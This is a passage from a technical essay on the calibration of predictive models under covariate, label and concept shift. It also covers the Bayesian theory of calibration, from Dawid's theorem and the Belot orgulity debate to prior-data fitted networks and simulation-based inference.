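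That seems to suggest that networks learn nearly exact probabilities on their source distribution. But the method can only find differences between the regions it compares, so the true grouping loss may be larger. More importantly, rare groups add little to either the training loss or the grouping loss on the source, but they can add more to the grouping loss once a shift makes them common.

#### When calibration survives

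A bound makes this precise. Write w(x) for the importance weight, which is how many times more probable an input is under the target than under the source. Suppose w(x) is never greater than some number U. Averaging over cases with the same output can only cancel errors, so the ECE is at most the average distance between f(X) and q(X), and

ECE on target ≤ E_T|f(X) − q(X)| = E_S[w(X) × |f(X) − q(X)|] ≤ U × E_S|f(X) − q(X)|.

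If the outputs are off by 0.01 on average in the source, and no input becomes more than five times as common, the ECE on the target is at most 0.05. Very young patients were 1% of the training data, so the network's error of 0.3 on them added only 0.003 to its average error. In a children's hospital they are 100 times as common, and the ECE can reach 0.3. If the target contains inputs that the source never produces, no finite U exists and the bound gives no guarantee. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, need the same cap on w(x) for their bound, which also allows for errors in estimating the weights.

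Calibration survives covariate shift if the probabilities are exact, but they don't have to be. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the necessary and sufficient condition. The frequency behind each output stays the same if and only if the average of q(X), over all cases with that output, is the same in the source and the target. In the scan example, this average falls from 0.7 to 0.54. It would have stayed at 0.7 if the number of scans of both kinds at the clinic had grown by the same factor.

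Dong and colleagues illustrate the condition with a single numerical input x, which clusters around −0.5 in the source and +0.5 in the target. The model's output is 1 − 0.25x² and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|, so both are the same for x and −x. At x = −1 and x = 1, the model outputs 0.75 but the true probability is 0.5, so the model is overconfident by 25 points. The target has more cases at 1 and fewer at −1 than the source, but the overconfidence at this output is the same in both.

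The condition can also be written with importance weights. A model that is calibrated on the source stays calibrated if, among cases with the same output, the weights are uncorrelated with the model's errors. At the clinic, the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for scans with bleeding and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for scans with spots. The model's output is 0.2 too low for bleeding and 0.2 too high for spots, so the weighted average error is 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2 − 1.8 × 0.2) = −0.16, the same loss of 16 points as before.

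Multicalibration is stronger than plain calibration but weaker than having exact probabilities. A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) describes earlier work showing that such a model stays calibrated under covariate shift if the collection of groups is rich enough. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) states a similar theorem, which requires the importance weights to be close to some function in the collection used for training. If the software had been calibrated separately for bleeding and for spots, it would have output 0.9 and 0.5, and it would have stayed calibrated however the mix of the two changed. A change in the mix of groups that were not included in training could still break its calibration.

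### Concept shift

When P(Y | X) changes, even a model that gave exactly the right probabilities on the source data becomes wrong. Suppose a bank's model gives every applicant the correct probability of default, which is 10% for one group. Interest rates then rise steeply, and 20% of similar applicants default. The model's prediction for this group is now 10 percentage points too low, and training on more data from before the rise would only have reinforced the 10% estimate.

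A model can still be calibrated by chance after the data change. If half the applicants with an output of 10% are builders and half are nurses, and the default rate rises to 15% for builders and falls to 5% for nurses, the overall rate remains 10%. The model is still calibrated, but its output is now too low for the builders and too high for the nurses.

Concept shift can also be invisible without labels. The literature on monitoring calls it real drift, as opposed to virtual drift, in which only the inputs change; *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) surveys both. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a short proof that monitoring without labels can miss real drift. Anything a monitoring system calculates without labels, such as the network's outputs, its average confidence or its disagreement with other networks,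 is a function of the inputs, so its distribution stays the same if the distribution of the inputs does. When the paper's experiments changed only the outcomes, none of its monitoring measures changed at all.

Suppose a network correctly outputs 0 or 1 for every input, and then every outcome reverses. Its ECE rises from 0 to 1, the largest possible value, but the inputs and outputs don't change, so monitoring them wouldn't reveal the error.

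The inputs and the outcomes often change together. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that drift detectors without labels rely on this assumption, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise says they can find only changes that involve the inputs. An alarm from such a detector is useful, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the network is still calibrated. Label shift is easier to notice because, if ill and healthy people have different scans, a change in the number of ill people also changes the mix of scans.

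Knowing the new base rate isn't enough to repair concept shift. Tasche shows that there is generally more than one way to adjust a model's outputs so that their average matches a new base rate. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers have a 2% chance of default and half have 10%, which gives 6% overall. Next year the borrowers look the same, but the bank expects 9% of them to default. The two groups' rates could then be 3% and 15%, or 5% and 13%, since both pairs average 9%. Choosing between them requires either an assumption about the kind of shift or some labels.

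### A bound that holds for any shift

Whatever the kind of shift, the ECE can't change by more than a certain amount if the source and target distributions are close. The usual measure of closeness is the total variation distance, or TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same case. The bound is

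ECE on target ≤ ECE on source + 2 × TV.

The proof starts from another way to write the ECE, which *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) also gives. Here the ECE means the ideal version without bins, the average of |P(Y=1 | f(X)) − f(X)|. Like the smooth calibration error in the previous section, it is the largest average of

g = b(f(X)) × (Y − f(X)).

where b may be any function with values between −1 and 1, smooth or not. The average is largest when b is +1 for outputs that are too low and −1 for outputs that are too high. Every gap then counts as positive, so the largest average is exactly the ECE.

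When b is the best choice for the target, the average of g over the target is the ECE on the target. Moving from source to target adds a total probability of TV to some cases and removes the same amount from others. Since g always lies between −1 and 1, each change can raise its average by at most TV, so its average over the target is at most 2 × TV above the average of the same g over the source. That source average is at most the ECE on the source, because b may not be the best choice there.

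The factor of 2 can't be reduced much. Suppose every source case gets an output of 0.9, and 90% of them are positive. In the target, cases of a new kind replace the negative 10%, and these all get an output of 0 but are positive. The TV is 0.1, so the bound on the ECE is 0.2. The actual ECE is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

Usually, though, the bound is very loose:

| Shift | TV | Bound on target ECE | Actual target ECE |
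|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence falls from 50% to 5%, outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Scans with bleeding and spots go from 50:50 to 10:90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| The same change in scans, with exact outputs of 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |

The TV includes every difference between the distributions, even those unrelated to the model's errors. If a hospital replaces its scanner and each machine leaves its own faint pattern of noise, the pattern identifies which machine made a scan. The TV is then 1 and the bound is at least 2, which is uninformative because an ECE can never exceed 1. Yet the software may work as well as before.

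One can tighten the bound by comparing only the distributions of the pair (f(X), Y), since g depends on the input only through f(X). If the new scanner doesn't affect the outputs or the outcomes, this smaller TV is 0. For the software that outputs 0.7 for all scans with bleeding or spots, it is 0.16, and the bound falls from 0.80 to 0.32. But measuring this TV requires labels from the target, and anyone with enough of those can measure the ECE directly.

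*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves a similar bound, with a factor of 5, for the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in the outputs that would make the model perfectly calibrated. Unlike the ECE without bins, this distance doesn't jump when the outputs change slightly. If a model outputs 0.5 for two equally common inputs, one always negative and the other always positive, its ECE is 0. If it outputs 0.499 and 0.501 instead, its ECE is 0.499, though its distance from calibration is only 0.001.

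### What a wrong probability costs

A miscalibrated probability does harm when it changes what someone does. Suppose a needless treatment is as bad as a missed illness, and count each as one unit of harm. Then treating is better whenever the probability of illness is above 50%.

At the clinic with 5% prevalence, 140 of the 1,000 people get an output of 0.9, so the doctors treat all of them. Only 45 are ill, and the 95 needless treatments cause 95 units of harm. If the doctors had known the probability was 32%, they would have treated none of the 140, and the 45 missed illnesses would have caused 45 units of harm. The wrong probability therefore adds 50 units of harm, an average of 0.36 per person who got 0.9.

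Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give the general formula. Let a be the cost of a needless treatment and b the cost of a missed illness, so the best threshold is t = a/(a + b). If the output and the true rate behind it are on opposite sides of t, the expected extra cost per case is

(a + b) × |true rate − t|.

If the predicted probability and the true rate are on the same side of the threshold, the extra loss is zero. At the clinic, the formula gives an extra loss of 2 × |0.32 − 0.50| = 0.36. For the retina software that outputs 0.7 when the true rate is 0.54, the extra loss is zero at a threshold of 50%, because treating is right either way. At a threshold of 60%, the same error would reverse the decision. The ECE doesn't depend on the threshold, so users can't tell from it how much harm the miscalibration will do.

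Perez-Lebel and colleagues separate this harm from the harm caused by grouping loss, which remains even when the model is calibrated. If the two kinds of scan are equally common and the treatment threshold is 60%, everyone with an output of 0.7 gets treatment, including the patients with faint spots, whose true probability is only 50%. No correction based on the output alone can help them, because the software gives them the same number as the patients with bleeding.

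Moving the decision threshold provably reduces the loss from miscalibration as much as correcting the outputs does, as long as the true probability never falls when the output rises. Label shift meets this condition if the network was calibrated on the source data. At 5% prevalence, an output of 0.95 from a network trained at 50% prevalence corresponds to a true probability of 50%. A clinic with a known prevalence of 5% that wants to treat patients whose true probability is above 50% could therefore leave the network unchanged and treat only those whose output is above 0.95.

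## What does it mean in Bayesian terms for training and test data to share a prior?

The correction for label shift needs only the new base rates. Saerens and colleagues, like many older writers on pattern recognition, call a base rate an "a priori probability", because it is the probability of a class before anyone has seen the input. In Bayesian statistics, however, a prior usually means a probability distribution over all the distributions that might have generated the data.

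Two people can agree about the base rate and still have different priors. Ann knows that her coin is fair. Ben thinks his coin's long-run rate of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Both give the first toss a 50% chance of heads, so they have the same class prior. After each coin lands heads three times in a row, Ann still gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, but Ben gives it 80%, because a coin weighted towards heads is more likely to produce three heads.

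Training and test data share a class prior if each class makes up the same fraction of both. Sharing a prior in the Bayesian sense is a condition on how whole learning problems arise. If this condition holds and the learner calculates correctly, its probabilities are exactly calibrated, even after very few training cases.

### First a world, then its cases

A world, labeled θ, is one possible data-generating distribution. For the retina software, a world specifies which scans a clinic sees and how often each kind of scan goes with disease. In the Bayesian picture, a world is first drawn from the prior Π, so a world with a prior probability of 10% is drawn 10% of the time. That world then produces the training data D and, independently, a test case with input X and outcome Y. The learner sees D and X, but not θ.

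The learner uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each world. Worlds in which the observed data were likely gain probability, and the others lose it. The posterior predictive probability is the average over worlds that results:

f(D, X) = Σ_θ P_θ(Y=1 | X) × Π(θ | D, X).

(With a continuous range of worlds, the sum becomes an integral.) By the rules of probability, this average equals P(Y=1 | D, X). So if the two-stage process ran very many times, f(D, X) would be the share of runs with this D and X in which the outcome was 1.

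Calibration follows in one step, as it did for a network that outputs the true probability at every input. The share of cases with outcome 1 is p within every combination of training data and input that leads to the output p, so it is also p overall:

P(Y=1 | f=p) = E[P(Y=1 | D, X) | f=p] = E[f | f=p] = p.

This argument holds for any amount of training data. A Bayesian with no training data predicts the average rate under the prior, which is calibrated but uninformative, like the forecaster who repeats the base rate every morning. More data make the probabilities sharper.

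The proof averages over worlds as well as cases, so the same probabilities can be wrong within a single world. Suppose a bag holds 1,000 coins, half of which land heads 80% of the time and half 20% of the time. Someone who knows this tosses each coin once. If a coin lands heads, the probability that it is of the 80% kind is 0.8, so the chance that it lands heads again is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

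| Kind of coin | Coins | First toss heads | Both tosses heads | Rate of second heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% heads | 500 | 400 | 320 | 0.80 |
| 20% heads | 500 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 340 | 0.68 |

The forecast of 0.68 is right on average across the bag. It is 12 points too low for the 400 coins of the 80% kind and 48 points too high for the 100 coins of the 20% kind, and these errors cancel. An engineer who trains a network at one hospital is like someone holding a single coin from the bag. Even a perfect Bayesian could have an ECE well above zero at that hospital, because calibration is guaranteed only on average over the hospitals that the prior describes.

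### What the guarantee needs

The proof assumes that the test case comes from the same world as the training data, and that worlds occur in the proportions the prior assigns them. Ben's coin shows what happens when either assumption fails.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the rule that Ben should follow. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads after r heads in n tosses is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is 4/5 after three heads in three tosses. A coin with a long-run rate of heads θ lands heads n times in a row with probability θⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all rates from 0 to 1. So of 1,000 coins drawn from the uniform prior, about 250 will land heads three times in a row, and about 200 of those will land heads a fourth time.

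Now suppose that the coins really come from a Beta(10,10) distribution, which peaks at one half and puts over nine in ten of the coins' rates between 0.3 and 0.7. The right rule for these coins is (r + 10)/(n + 20), which adds nine more heads and nine more tails to the counts than Ben does. After three heads in three flips it gives 13/23, or about 0.57, because three heads from a nearly fair coin are mostly luck.

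The table compares Ben's forecasts with the actual rate of heads on the fourth toss. In the last column, the first three tosses used a coin drawn from the uniform prior, as Ben assumes, but somebody replaced it before the fourth toss with another coin drawn from the same prior.

| Heads in three tosses | Ben's forecast | Uniform coins | Beta(10,10) coins | Replaced coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
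| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ECE of Ben's forecasts | | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

More tosses reduce the error caused by a wrong prior. If a coin lands heads 180 times in 300, Ben's rule gives 0.599 and the rule based on the right prior gives 0.594. But if the coin is then replaced, having tossed the old one more makes Ben's calibration worse, because his forecasts move further from 0.50 in one direction or the other, and the ECE rises towards 0.25. Similarly, extra training data from the hospital can make up for a network's poor initial assumptions about it, but not for a move to a different population.

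Data can correct a prior only if the prior gives the truth some probability. Someone who is sure that every coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time will never settle on 50% for a fair one. If they start out thinking the two kinds are equally likely, each extra head multiplies the odds of the 80% kind by four, so a lead of four heads makes those odds 256 to 1 and the forecast almost 0.80. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, one side leads by four or more about three-quarters of the time, so the forecast is usually close to 0.20 or 0.80.

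The general condition is that the true distribution lies in the support of the prior, which roughly means that the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small. Under this condition, Liu, Kioumourtzoglou and colleagues (2019) proved in *Accurate Uncertainty Estimation and Decomposition in Ensemble Learning* that their Bayesian method for combining several prediction models gives an estimate of the data-generating distribution that approaches the truth as the sample grows. The speed of convergence depends on how far the truth lies from the distributions to which the prior gives most probability.

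A Bayesian can also allow for the world changing between training and test. If Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody replaced his coin, his forecast after three heads becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. That is calibrated if replacements do happen 10% of the time. So the training and test data can come from different worlds, as long as each pair of training and test worlds occurs as often as the learner assumes. But it is hard to know how often worlds change and in what ways. Someone who trains a network on simulated worlds can choose these frequencies, but only inside the simulation.

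### A student that knows how its teacher was made

Learning theorists often study a setup with two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher has random weights from a known distribution and labels inputs with some random noise. The student gets these labeled inputs and has to predict the labels of new ones. Each possible set of teacher weights is a world, so the two-stage proof applies. The student is exactly calibrated over many teachers if it uses the correct weight distribution and noise size, and averages its predictions over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability.

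The smallest teacher has one weight w. Suppose w is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For an input x, the teacher produces the score w × x plus noise drawn from the same bell curve. The student is trained on one example, the input x = 1 with a score of 2. Since w and the noise have the same variance, Bayes' rule attributes half of the score to each, and the posterior for w is a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1/2.

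The student must now give the probability that the next score will be above zero. In general, if the posterior for w × x has mean m and variance v, and the noise has variance s², the answer is

Φ(m / √(s² + v)),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard bell-shaped variable is below a. For another input of x = 1, this is Φ(1/√1.5), or 79%. A student that keeps only its best guess, w = 1, leaves out v and gets Φ(1), or 84%. The second student has the right prior, the right noise and the right best guess, but it is overconfident because it ignores that w might not be 1.

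Ordinary training also produces a single set of weights, so a network can be overconfident in this way even if its built-in assumptions suit the data. Leaving out v has the same effect as not dividing by √(1 + v/s²), which works much like a temperature. This divisor is 1.22 at x = 1. At x = 3, which is further from the training example, v is 4.5 and the divisor is 2.35. The student with one weight gives 99.9% at x = 3, while the right answer is 90%. Because the two inputs need different divisors, a single temperature can't be correct for both.

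The exact student stays calibrated at x = 3, even though all its training data had x = 1. More generally, covariate shift does not harm its calibration, as long as nobody uses hidden knowledge of the teacher's weights to choose the test inputs. But the student must use the correct noise variance. If the variance of the teacher's noise is 4 instead of 1, a score of 2 is weaker evidence about w, and the correct probability at x = 1 is 57%. A student that still used a variance of 1 would give 79%.

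### Testing the calculation with simulated worlds

For most models, the posterior can't be calculated with a formula, so statisticians use programs that draw random samples from it. The two-stage picture gives a way to find mistakes in these programs. Samantha Cook, Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed such a test in 2006, and Sean Talts and colleagues developed a version called simulation-based calibration in 2018.

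The documentation of Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, explains the reasoning in *Bayes is calibrated by construction*. A computer draws a parameter value from the prior and uses it to simulate data. The program under test receives only the data and produces, say, 99 draws from the posterior. Given the data, the original value is also a draw from the posterior, so it should be equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the values are sorted by size. The tester repeats this many times and checks that every place occurs about equally often. If it does, the program's 90% intervals will contain the true value 90% of the time.

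Mistakes produce recognisable patterns in the ranks. If a program's posterior draws cluster too tightly, the true value ranks first or last among them more often than in any other place. A simpler program that only forecasts coin tosses can fail a similar test if, after r heads in n tosses, it reports r/n instead of (r + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability of another head. After three heads in three tosses, it gives a probability of 100%, but only 80% of the simulated coins that start this way land heads again.

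The test can't reveal a wrong prior, because the computer draws its worlds from the same prior that the program assumes. A program that correctly applied Ben's uniform prior would pass, but its probability of heads would still be 23 points too high for coins drawn from Beta(10,10) that had landed heads three times.

### Why assume two stages?

The retina software's data come from one actual hospital. It may seem odd to treat that hospital as a random draw from a prior, since nobody observes such a draw. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who held that probabilities are degrees of belief, showed in the 1930s that a much simpler judgement leads to the same model.

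The judgement is that the cases are exchangeable, so their order doesn't matter. Suppose someone holds this view about a sequence of coin tosses, however long the sequence becomes. De Finetti's theorem then guarantees that there is a distribution Π over rates θ between 0 and 1 such that, for any particular sequence with r heads in n tosses,

P(sequence) = ∫ θ^r (1 − θ)^(n−r) dΠ(θ).

The right side is the two-stage process, in which a rate is drawn from Π and the tosses are then independent with that rate. So anyone who considers the order of the tosses irrelevant has probabilities of this form, whether or not they believe in worlds or lotteries. The theorem doesn't determine Π. Ann and Ben both consider their tosses exchangeable, but Ann's Π puts all its probability on a rate of one half, while Ben's is uniform.

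The condition that the sequence could go on forever is necessary. If a deck has two cards and one is an ace, both orders are equally probable, but the chance of drawing two aces is zero. For a coin with an unknown rate of heads θ, the chance of two heads is the average of θ², which is at least the square of the average rate. To match the deck, the average rate would have to be 1/2, making the chance of two heads at least 1/4, so no prior over coins can give the same probabilities as the deck. For large populations the difference is negligible.

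The theorem extends from coin tosses to pairs of inputs and outcomes, where each world is a joint distribution of both. For a network, the judgement that order is irrelevant must cover the training and test cases together. A doctor might consider the order of patients irrelevant within the hospital and within the screening programme, but still think it matters which of the two a patient came from. This doctor is considering two worlds, possibly related, and can't simply treat data from one as data from the other.

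A judgement of exchangeability can be mistaken. Suppose each toss repeats the previous result 90% of the time. Heads and tails are equally common in the long run, so Ben's forecasts approach 50%, half the tosses land heads, and he seems perfectly calibrated. But among tosses that follow a head, 90% land heads while Ben still forecasts about 50%. Dawid recommends checking subsets like this, because comparing Ben's forecasts with the overall frequency of heads can hardly reveal his mistake.

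### The forecaster's view of his own calibration

Weather is not exchangeable, but Dawid's main theorem doesn't require exchangeability, or even a model of the weather. It concerns a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. Each evening he gives the probability of rain for the next day, using everything he has learned so far.

Someone then picks the days on which to judge him. The rule for picking may depend on the forecast and on everything already known the evening before, but not on the next day's weather. For example, it may select days with a forecast near 30%, or days that follow rain. If the rule selects infinitely many days, the gap between the average forecast on those days and the share of them with rain shrinks to zero with probability 1, according to the forecaster's own probabilities.

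The proof looks at the daily errors, meaning the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Given what the forecaster knows the evening before, he expects each error to be zero on average, so the errors are uncorrelated. Divide the error on the first selected day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3, and so on, and add up the results. The variance of a single error is at most 1/4, so the variance of the whole sum is at most

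1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41.

A sum of this kind with bounded variance converges to a finite value with probability 1, which can happen only if the plain average of the errors shrinks to zero.

All the expectations in this proof are calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities, so a coherent forecaster can still be wrong about the weather. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane points out that a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent. Dawid's theorem applies to this person too, so they will be certain that they are calibrated until an odd-numbered day is dry.

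The theorem guarantees actual calibration only if the prior is linked to the world. Dawid provides this link for a forecaster whose model includes the true distribution and whose prior covers the whole model. If the true distribution can also be identified from the data, then under mild technical conditions the forecasts approach the true probabilities and so become calibrated. The two-stage proof gives calibration immediately, but only averaged over worlds.

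Dawid saw his own theorem as a problem for Bayesians. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. After many days, the maximum has exceeded his figure 80% of the time. He already used all past weather to choose each figure, so by his own probabilities these events are like tosses of a fair coin. If he is coherent, he must attribute the 80% to chance and keep giving the next day 50%, so he cannot conclude from the record that his way of learning about the weather is faulty.

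A coherent forecaster gives probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, even though this can happen. That conflicts with Cromwell's rule, which says not to give zero probability to anything that might really happen. Dawid wrote that this conflict shook his confidence in coherence as a universal standard. He saw no such dilemma for a statistical system, such as a medical diagnosis program tuned on a training set of patients. Nobody regards such a program as infallible, and its users will change or discard it once it is clearly miscalibrated. He thought forecasters should treat their own probabilities just as tentatively, though doing so is incoherent.

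Kadane did not find the forecaster's certainty unreasonable, since it concerns an infinitely distant future in which the forecaster expects to have learned everything except pure chance. He also doubted that anyone could have the required probabilities, because the forecaster would have to decide in advance how to respond to every future observation and every new theory of the weather.

### Are Bayesians too sure of themselves?

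In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) turned Dawid's worry into an argument against Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. His argument mainly concerns the theorems that make Bayesians certain their opinions will converge to the truth, but he also applies it to calibration. A Bayesian must give zero probability to being miscalibrated forever, even though, in one mathematical sense, almost every possible sequence of data would make her so.

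Belot explains that sense with a game in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*. Two players build an infinite sequence of snowy and snowless days by taking turns adding a finite block of days of any length. Player 1 wants a given forecaster to be calibrated on the finished sequence, and Player 2 wants the forecaster to fail. On her turns, Player 2 makes it snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so the forecast is off by at least 0.5 every day. If she adds enough days, she can push the average error above 0.25 on either the days with low forecasts or those with high ones, whatever happened before. She does this on every turn, so at least one of these averages does not converge to zero.

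Mathematicians call a set of sequences meagre if Player 2 can always keep the result out of it, and they call a property typical if it holds for every sequence outside some meagre set. So miscalibration is typical for every forecaster, Bayesian or not. Oakes (1985) had already proved that no forecasting rule is calibrated on every possible sequence, but did not show how common the failures are. Belot objects that a Bayesian, even one who knows all this, is not allowed to think there is even a small chance that she will fail.

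One reply is that "typical" in this sense has little to do with "probable". Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, use an example that Belot suggested to them. If a coin is fair, the share of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but the set of sequences in which this happens is meagre. So anyone forbidden to give probability 1 to a meagre set could never believe that a coin is fair. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reject Belot's argument because such requirements have unacceptable consequences.

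Nielsen and Stewart think this reply misses the best version of the argument. Belot needs to claim only that people should be allowed to give their own failure a positive probability, not that they must. A believer in fair coins can accept that. Belot also anticipates the objection that the sequences on which a Bayesian fails are far-fetched, like the possibility that all of life is a dream. He replies that they include ordinary scientific possibilities. For instance, a scientist may not know whether the record of a physical system repeats forever or only appears to repeat for long stretches.

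In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) replies that the argument does not work against Bayesians who give up countable additivity. This axiom requires the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. De Finetti rejected it because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. The tickets' chances should sum to 1, but they sum to zero if each chance is zero and to infinity if each is the same positive number. Without the axiom, a Bayesian may give a positive probability to never converging to the truth. Nielsen and Stewart defend and extend Elga's reply. The reply does not clearly settle Dawid's worry about calibration, because he used countable additivity in his proof but believed that his general conclusion would hold without it.

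How serious the problem is also depends on the question. For a coin with an unknown rate, Belot agrees that any prior with some probability near every rate is essentially certain to converge to the true rate. *Pride and Probability* proves that convergence to the truth is typical, even in Belot's sense, for several natural classes of problems, but that every sufficiently complex class includes problems for which it isn't typical.

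Belot concedes that none of this troubles practical statisticians, because infinite sequences are remote from their work. But both sides of the dispute start by agreeing that a Bayesian's confidence in her own calibration follows from her assumptions, whatever they are, so it can't be evidence for them. That is the useful part for someone deciding whether to trust a trained network.

### Checking the assumptions against frequencies

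The evidence has to come from outside the model. In *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, Rubin (1984) argued that Bayesians should do frequency calculations as well as choose a model and apply Bayes' theorem. For example, they could work out how often a method's 90% intervals would contain the true value, or how often its 70% forecasts would come true, if the method were used many times.

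Such a calculation can assume a single world instead of averaging over the prior. Suppose Ben's coin is fair. After three tosses his forecast will be 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, while the actual chance of heads is always 0.50. His ECE in this world is therefore 0.15. After 100 tosses it is about 0.04. If he knows that most coins are nearly fair, he can see from these figures that three tosses are too few for his rule. He could not have seen this by averaging over his own prior.

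Roderick Little made this a general programme in a 2005 address to the American Statistical Association. His *Calibrated Bayes* proposes a compromise between Bayesian and frequency-based statistics that draws on the work of Rubin and George Box. In Box's view, as Dawid describes it, scientists build a Bayesian model, test it against reality, and replace it when it fails. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* argues that frequency evaluations remain relevant even to someone who prefers Bayesian methods, because Bayesian models are oversimplifications too.

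Ben can test his uniform prior by collecting many coins that have landed heads three times and tossing each once more. If about 80% land heads, the result is consistent with his prior. If only 57% do, his calculation was right, but the coins came from a different distribution than the one his prior describes.

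## What happens when a network's prior does not match the world?

Ben's forecasts were miscalibrated for coins that didn't come from his uniform prior, although his arithmetic was correct. A neural network in his position can also get the arithmetic wrong, because it learns the arithmetic from examples. If those examples come from the wrong prior, they may include nothing like the real data, and the network's output can then be far from the answer that an exact Bayesian with the same wrong prior would give.

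Some networks learn from a prior written as a computer program, which lets researchers tell the two errors apart. In most networks, the prior is only implicit in the architecture and training.

### Learning Bayesian inference from made-up data

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the prior-data fitted network. Its input is a whole dataset plus one new case, and its output is a probability for each possible outcome of the new case. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Training repeats three steps many times:

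1. Draw a world from the prior.
2. Generate a small dataset from that world and hide some of the outcomes.
3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy of its predictions for the hidden outcomes.

After that the weights stay fixed. A user enters a real dataset and gets a prediction in a single pass, without any further training.

For example, suppose the program draws each coin from Ben's uniform prior and tosses it four times, and the network predicts the fourth toss from the first three. Among the simulated coins that begin with three heads, 80% land heads on the fourth toss, so an output of 0.8 gives the lowest expected cross-entropy on them. Ben's forecast is also 0.8, but the network never calculates a posterior or receives any coin's rate of heads.

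The same argument applies to any dataset D and new input X. The loss is lowest when the output is P(Y=1 | D, X), the posterior predictive probability. Müller and colleagues prove that a network reaches this value for every dataset the prior can produce, if the network is flexible enough and training finds the lowest possible loss. They also build the judgement of exchangeability into the architecture by leaving out the part of a transformer that records the order of its inputs, so reordering the cases can't change the prediction.

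Müller and colleagues used Gaussian processes to test how closely a trained network matches exact Bayesian predictions. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs, and in its simplest form a formula gives the exact posterior. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and stayed close for datasets of up to 2,000 cases. In a harder version without an exact formula, the network was more accurate than two standard approximations and at least 200 times faster than either. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar check on a different task, using priors with only two, five or ten possible worlds. The gap between the transformer and the exact Bayesian method was small compared with the error that uncertainty about the true world causes in the exact method. TabPFN, a later network of this kind, makes predictions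 for ordinary tables of data.

All of these checks used data drawn from the network's training prior. The loss is an average over such data, so it hardly constrains the output for a dataset that is very improbable under that prior. Suppose every simulated coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the real coin is fair. If it lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, an exact Bayesian with this prior would forecast a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, because the result is equally likely with either kind of simulated coin. But only about one simulated dataset in 60 billion would have 50 heads. A billion training datasets would probably include none, so the network's forecast would depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

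### When the prior is a simulator

Scientists often have a program that simulates a process, such as an epidemic, and want to know which parameter values would produce the data they observed. In neural posterior estimation, they draw parameters θ from a prior, run the simulator to get data x, and train a network to output a probability distribution q(θ | x). The loss is

E[−log q(θ | x)],

averaged over simulated pairs of θ and x. It is lowest when q is the exact posterior. A calibrated network's 90% regions contain the true parameters 90% of the time.

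This method is fast once the network has been trained. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) mentions a study that used it to analyse more than a million datasets, which would have taken years with ordinary sampling. The paper also points out that training tacitly assumes the simulator produces the same distribution of data as the world does. Scientists need a network that is accurate on real data, so the loss should be averaged over real data. But nobody has enough real data, and its parameters are unknown, so the loss is averaged over simulated data instead, which is harmless only if that assumption holds.

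Overconfidence can occur even when the simulator is right. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) report in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* that it is common when the network trains on few simulations. They reduce it by minimising the worst loss over distributions close to the simulated data. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) finds that averaging several networks consistently widens the credible regions, though not always by enough, and that overconfidence can persist even with a large number of simulations.

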